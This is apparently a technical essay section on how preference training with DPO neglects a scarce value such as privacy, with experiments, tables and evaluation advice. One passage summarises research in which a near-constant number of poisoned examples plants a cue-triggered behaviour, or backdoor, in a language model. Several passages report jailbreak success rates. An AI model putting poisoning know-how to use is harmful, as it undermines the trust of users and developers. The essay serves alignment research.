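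But in the proof, the learned cost model's scores determine whether the limit is broken, so the guarantee covers bad luck in the choice of test prompts but not the cost model's mistakes. If the scores have a standard deviation of 5, a test on 4,000 prompts at 90 percent confidence adds a margin of only 0.1. If the cost model understates harm by 1 on average, more prompts would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. Chittepu and colleagues also trained their cost model without the safe-or-harmful labels, so zero on its scale doesn't necessarily mark the boundary between safe and harmful.

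In one external evaluation, GPT-4 judged their model's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29. This is evidence of an improvement over Safe RLHF, but it does not show that either model meets a minimum standard. To check a minimum standard for privacy, the developer would need people to judge whether each response in a fresh sample from the policy is acceptable.

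### The costs of keeping values apart

Separate training need not take more computation. If each specialist trains only on its own pairs, the two together process the same 10,000 pairs as a joint model. But storage and tuning grow with the number of values. Trying eight settings for each of five specialists takes 40 training runs. Merging the specialists leaves a single model to run, whereas PRISM needs a branch for every value plus the negative branch, so its memory use and computation per token grow with the number of values.

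All the methods that split the data also depend on value labels, and labeling mistakes do more damage than when all the data is pooled. In the earlier example, the classifier mislabeled 190 helpfulness pairs as privacy. Those mistakes would make no difference to a joint model trained without reweighting, but the mislabeled pairs would make up almost a third of a privacy specialist's training data.

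The privacy specialist also learns from less varied data. Without helpfulness pairs to counter a habit of short refusals, it may refuse everything, and merging would carry some of that habit into answers about spreadsheets. It also misses what it could have learned from the helpfulness pairs about good answers in general. In the translation experiments by Choi and colleagues, a model learned more from scarce Romanian data after it had learned to translate into French. A developer could try the same order by training the privacy specialist from a copy of the helpfulness model, though this could undo some of the copy's helpfulness.

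## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

A developer whose model handles privacy badly cannot tell from that alone whether to reweight the pairs, collect more of them or train for longer. But the explanations of neglect predict different effects when one feature of the training changes. The table shows each explanation's prediction for the policy's answers to new privacy prompts.

| Change | Pooled loss | Competing gradients | Too few examples |
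|---|---|---|---|
| Lower share, same count | Worse where the values compete | Worse, especially in short runs | No change |
| Higher count, same share | No change | Better only through the extra updates | Better |
| Both values judged on the same prompts instead of separate ones | Much worse | Worse, because gradients conflict more | No change |
| Larger model | Better, unless labels contradict each other | Better if conflict falls | Better if the model already knows more about privacy |
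| Longer training | No lasting improvement | Better | Better on the 500 pairs, not on new prompts |
| More weight on privacy | Better, at some cost to helpfulness | Better | Little change, or memorisation |

If privacy is already good and none of these changes matters much, the results favour the view that unequal data does little harm.

Bai and colleagues found that large reward models were less sensitive to the mix of data, but this finding does not tell the three explanations apart, because a larger model could do better under any of them. Changing the number of examples separately from their share of the data can distinguish a shortage of examples from the other two causes. Longer training can then help distinguish the pooled loss from competing gradients.

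But it is hard to change only one thing. If a developer keeps the 500 privacy pairs and enlarges the pool from 1,000 to 10,000, one pass through the data also takes ten times as many updates. If the developer keeps the number of updates the same instead, training draws each privacy pair a tenth as often. A careful experiment would include both versions.

### The specialist comparison

The key comparison is between the joint model and a specialist trained on only the same 500 privacy pairs. If the specialist also fails on new privacy prompts, the likely cause is scarcity, because its training included no helpfulness pairs to compete with the privacy pairs. If the specialist succeeds where the joint model fails, the 500 pairs held enough information, and the cause is pooling or optimisation. The prompts have to be new because a specialist can do well on its training pairs by memorising them.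 AutoMixAlign's excess loss has this weakness.

To separate pooling from optimisation, the developer can look for a model of the same size that does better on privacy, for example by training longer or with another method, and compare the two models' pooled losses. Suppose the joint model has a loss of 0.30 on the helpfulness pairs and 0.65 on the privacy pairs, for a pooled loss of 0.3175. If the alternative has losses of 0.31 and 0.40, its pooled loss is 0.3145. Optimisation is then at fault, because joint training failed to find a model with a lower pooled loss. If the alternative's helpfulness loss were instead 0.33, its pooled loss would be 0.3335. Minimising the pooled loss would then favour the joint model despite its worse privacy loss, which would point to pooling.

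Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, ran a similar comparison with more data. They trained three models with DPO on 4,000 safety pairs, either alone or pooled with 12,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF. The table shows how often jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak succeeded and how the models scored out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation.

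| Model | Jailbreaks, before | Jailbreaks, safety alone | Jailbreaks, pooled | MT-Bench, before | MT-Bench, safety alone | MT-Bench, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.05% | 15.95% | 29.95% | 7.65 | 7.64 | 7.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.30% | 6.45% | 21.15% | 7.43 | 7.37 | 7.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.70% | 0.05% | 37.20% | 6.55 | 2.04 | 6.19 |

The specialists were far safer than the pooled models, so a shortage of safety pairs cannot explain the difference. But a specialist can score well on safety by refusing everything. Mistral's specialist was almost useless in conversation, and Llama's fell from 54.5 to 11.8 percent on a test of general knowledge. The Qwen comparison is the fairest because its specialist lost almost 5 points in mathematics but otherwise stayed about as capable as before. The pooled Qwen model achieved 42 percent of the specialist's improvement on WildJailbreak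 and more than 70 percent on two other safety tests.

A specialist can also fail because of how it was trained. Mou and colleagues trained Qwen on the same 4,000 pairs with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Jailbreaks succeeded 29.40 percent of the time, almost the same rate as for the pooled model, although the LoRA specialist saw no helpfulness data. A comparison between a specialist and a joint model should therefore use the same training method for both, and a developer should try a few settings before attributing a failure to the data.

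Pooling can do harm even when each value has the same number of preference pairs. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, pooled DPO with about 10,000 existing pairs for each value raised harmlessness only from 46.7 to 56.2 percent, about a fifth of the gain from safety data alone. This comparison is loose because the two results come from different experiments and the safety pairs may differ. Pooled training did far better on pairs picked from 16 sampled responses, so the choice of pairs also mattered.

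A third model, trained only on the other value, can change the diagnosis. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, joint training kept 65 percent of the toxicity specialist's improvement over the untrained model, a statistically significant shortfall (p = 0.022). But training on emotional awareness alone reduced toxicity by about 0.146, more than half of the specialist's 0.243. Measured from that model instead of the untrained one, joint training kept only 13 percent of the specialist's improvement. In the running example, comparing the joint model with one trained only on the 9,500 helpfulness pairs would show how much of the joint model's privacy comes from the privacy pairs.

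Training a specialist on one value can show that pooling is not the problem. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026), training on clarity alone did not meaningfully improve on the starting model, so the researchers left the clarity specialist out of later experiments. If a joint model had also failed to become clearer, changing the mix of data would probably not have helped. The cause could be a weak reward for clarity or a starting model that was already clear enough, rather than a lack of data.

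### A fixed count in a growing pool

The specialist comparison lowers a value's share from 100 percent in a single step. Experiments that keep the value's count fixed while the pool grows show what happens at the shares in between, and three of them each had a different result.

Mou and colleagues found dilution when they used supervised fine-tuning to train models on 4,000 safety examples mixed with between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones. As they added general data, safety's share fell from 50 to 17 percent and the models' safety improved less.

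Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found almost no dilution. They studied corrupted training examples that teach a model a behaviour that appears only after a particular cue. With the number of corrupted examples fixed, increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected how well the model learned the behaviour.

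*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding data of another kind even strengthened what a model learned from a fixed set of examples. One experiment used 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for a bird and gets an obsolete name from an 1838 bird book. Trained on these alone, Qwen3-8B answered Michael's unrelated questions in a nineteenth-century persona 8.1 percent of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users get current names from the same book, it did so 71.9 percent of the time, while the persona remained rare for other users. In a similar experiment, training on only the original examples for as many steps as were used for the largest mixture did not produce the effect.

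Clarke and colleagues suggest that the added examples provide contrast. Without them, the training data doesn't show whether the unusual answers go with Michael or with questions about birds. Helpfulness pairs could do the same for privacy by showing that short refusals go with requests for personal data, not with requests in general.

The three results are compatible if the effect of a small share of examples depends on how easily the model can recognise when they apply. A name or a fixed cue is easy to recognise, whereas jailbreak prompts disguise harmful requests as ordinary ones. The pooled-loss explanation predicts the same dependence for values that share limited parameters. But all three experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they are only indirect evidence about DPO.

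*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small artificial example in which a model too simple to fit every preference chooses among three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. With ten comparisons for each pair, DPO gave the best response a probability of 48 percent. That probability was only 21 percent when the numbers of comparisons were unequal, and the average reward fell below that of the starting policy. In real language models, *DCRM* (2025) found that models learn features roughly in proportion to how common they are in the preference pairs. This is a correlation across datasets, and the features include irrelevant ones.

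There is less evidence on what happens when the number of examples of a value changes but their share of the data stays fixed. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) trained agents to learn skills from preference data. Shrinking the whole dataset mainly harmed safety and only mildly affected task performance, as the scarcity explanation would predict. Shorter training slightly lowered task performance, while safety stayed fairly stable. However, these agents were not chat models, and safety was not rare in the data because all the annotators shared the safety preference. Wang and colleagues studied language models with opposed preferences, such as taking and avoiding risks. Accuracy levelled off at about 1,000 training examples, though the prompts stated which preference to follow.

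### The privacy-ratio study

The August 2026 study *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* comes closest to the running example. In each of its privacy pairs, only the worse response reveals an invented private identifier. The researchers added 269, 538 or 1,076 of these pairs to 500 helpfulness pairs and 500 harmlessness pairs. The largest privacy set contains two copies of the middle one, so it raises privacy's share of the data without adding information. Both sets cover only 100 identifiers.

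The main privacy measure is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the hidden part of an identifier, given the beginning. Lower is better. The second measure is how well an attacker could tell which pairs the model was trained on, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. The researchers applied it only to the 2B model.

| Privacy pairs | Log-probability, 270M model | Log-probability, 2B model | Detection of training pairs, 2B model |
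|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.95 | −7.35 | 0.80 |
| 269 | −9.49 | −11.76 | 0.61 |
| 538 | −9.71 | −12.62 | 0.63 |
| 1,076 | −10.64 | −31.91 | 0.60 |

By the first measure, privacy improved with every increase in the number of privacy pairs, far more in the larger model. Detection fell once any privacy pairs were included and then hardly changed. That fall is partly due to averaging. With 1,076 privacy pairs, detection was 0.81 for both helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, about as high as without any privacy pairs, but detection for privacy pairs was close to chance, which lowered the average.

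Every run lasted 100 updates. The sets used to test detection contained between 83 and 100 training pairs, which suggests that a run drew about one pair per update. If so, a model was trained on about 21, 35 or 52 privacy pairs in the three conditions, regardless of how many were in the pool, while the number of helpfulness pairs fell from about 50 to 24. The study can therefore show that a few dozen privacy pairs quickly make a model less likely to produce certain strings, with little short-term effect on helpfulness. The runs were too short to show what happens after a full pass through the data, whether 500 privacy pairs are enough, or whether 9,500 helpfulness pairs would eventually overwhelm their effect.

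The tests also used the same 100 identifiers as the training pool, so they don't measure discretion in new situations. The model trained without privacy pairs had never seen these identifiers and gave each hidden token a probability well under 0.1 percent, so it had no secret to reveal. The researchers recommend a control that keeps the pool's size fixed by replacing other pairs with privacy pairs. This would rule out the effect of pool size, but privacy's share and count would still rise together. Comparing a pool that has 50 distinct privacy pairs, each repeated ten times, with a pool of the same size that has 500 distinct privacy pairs would isolate the value of new examples.

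### Measuring conflict before training

A developer can look for one cause of neglect before training anything. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, published in November, combine the preference labels with a separate score for each response on one criterion, such as safety or length. They turn the score into a cost $c$, which is higher when a response does worse on the criterion. In a conflict pair, the response marked as better has the higher cost. The diagnostic is

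$$\rho = \frac{\text{total cost reduction over the other pairs}}{\text{total cost increase over the conflict pairs}}$$

where each pair's reduction or increase is the difference in cost between its two responses. At the start of DPO, every pair has the same influence on the update. If learning a pair also shifts the policy's expected cost in proportion to that difference, a value below 1 means that training will make the policy worse on the criterion. Liu and Yan call this constraint drift.

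Suppose a privacy scorer finds that in 600 of the helpfulness pairs the better response reveals more personal data, raising the privacy-violation score by 0.5 on average. In the 500 privacy pairs the better response lowers the score by 0.4 on average, and the other pairs make no difference. Then $\rho$ is 200/300, or 0.67, and the policy should become less private. Counting only the privacy pairs would miss the 600 pairs that oppose them. Giving those 600 pairs an average weight of 0.67 would balance the two sides, at least at first.

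To test the prediction, Liu and Yan trained Qwen2.5-7B on six datasets, giving the conflict pairs average weights from 0 to 1. The last column shows the weight at which drift disappeared.

| Dataset | Criterion | Conflict pairs | Predicted balance | Observed balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Short answers | 57% | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K | Correctness | 71% | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| ARC | Correctness | 58% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
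| Math-Calc | Correctness | 56% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| TL;DR | Short summaries | 58% | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety | 2.5% | 1 or more | No harmful drift |

On all six datasets, the diagnostic correctly predicted whether ordinary DPO would cause harmful drift. But a much simpler rule, which predicts drift whenever more than half of the pairs conflict, would also have been right on all six. The diagnostic would outperform this rule on a dataset with a few severe conflicts or many trivial ones. Its estimates of the balancing weight were less accurate, and on four of the five datasets with drift they were too high to remove the drift completely.

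Removing every conflict pair stopped the drift but also prevented much of the learning. On four datasets, the models kept only 7 to 41 percent of the improvement that ordinary DPO made in the probability of the preferred response. Liu and Yan's method, CoDPO, reduces the weight of conflict pairs and adjusts the loss further if drift continues. On HelpSteer2, it cut drift from 59 to 18.7 characters per response. The size of the benefit is uncertain because in the paper's experiment with different weights, ordinary DPO drifted by only 20 characters on the same dataset. The researchers also calculated drift from the two recorded responses in each training pair, so it may not match the length of what the model writes.

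The diagnostic helps test for neglect mainly by revealing opposition that isn't visible in the labels. It requires a reliable privacy score, which 500 pairs may not provide. If $\rho$ is well above 1 and the trained policy still handles privacy badly, contradictory pairs are an unlikely cause, and the specialist comparison is the natural next test.

### How measurement hides neglect

All these experiments depend on measuring privacy well enough to notice a change, which overall scores can easily hide. If the test set has the same 95 to 5 split as the pool, a fall in privacy accuracy from 90 to 50 percent lowers overall accuracy by only 2 points, which a small gain in helpfulness would offset.

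Weighting the values equally in the evaluation does not solve the problem. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), reinforcement learning maximised an equally weighted sum of three rewards. Helpfulness rose from 0.580 to 0.676, while honesty fell from 0.304 to 0.292 and truthfulness from 0.189 to 0.146. The average of the three scores still rose, from 0.358 to 0.372.

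A judge's overall preference can't replace a separate score either. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined 5,168 comparisons of answers to clinical questions. In 46 percent of them, the preferred answer scored no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one, and in 4 percent it scored lower. In about a fifth of comparisons, the preferred answer had no advantage on any safety criterion.

Ties make win rates harder to interpret. When a judge compared CoDPO with ordinary DPO on the HelpSteer2 prompts, CoDPO won 14.1 percent of the time, lost 10.5 percent and tied 75.5 percent. Its win rate is 14 percent of all comparisons, 52 percent if ties count as half a win, or 57 percent if ties are left out. The reason for the ties matters too. Many of the honesty ties that Vári-Kakas and colleagues found came from prompts without a factual claim to check, and adding more prompts of that kind would not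 have made their test more sensitive. Similarly, privacy tests need prompts on which a careless answer would reveal private information.

Small test sets add noise. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent pairs, the approximate 95 percent interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70 percent accuracy, the 95 percent margin of error is 13 points for 50 privacy test pairs and 3 points for 950 helpfulness test pairs. To measure privacy as precisely as helpfulness, the developer would need about 950 privacy test pairs, almost twice the number available for training.

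Testing both models on the same pairs helps, but a very small test is still unreliable. Suppose that, of the 50 privacy pairs, only the specialist is right on nine and only the joint model is right on three. The specialist leads by 12 percentage points, but two equally good models that disagreed on 12 pairs would show a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time.

A large test set can also mislead if it only measures how the model ranks recorded responses. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a Portuguese-language model that ranked its DPO training pairs almost perfectly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests when it wrote its own answers. With only 16 prompts, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 20 percent, but that is still far below its ranking accuracy. DPO can make a refusal more probable relative to another recorded response without making it the answer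 the model gives. A privacy test should therefore include answers that the model writes itself.

Developers should report every value separately, with its interval, its wins, ties and losses, and the scores of the starting model and the specialist. They should also report the worst value, since an average can improve while that value declines. But the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low. If ten values all have a true accuracy of 70 percent and 50 test pairs each, the lowest measured score will be about 60 percent on average. A developer who finds a weak value should therefore test it again on new prompts, and preferably on several training runs, before trying to correct it.
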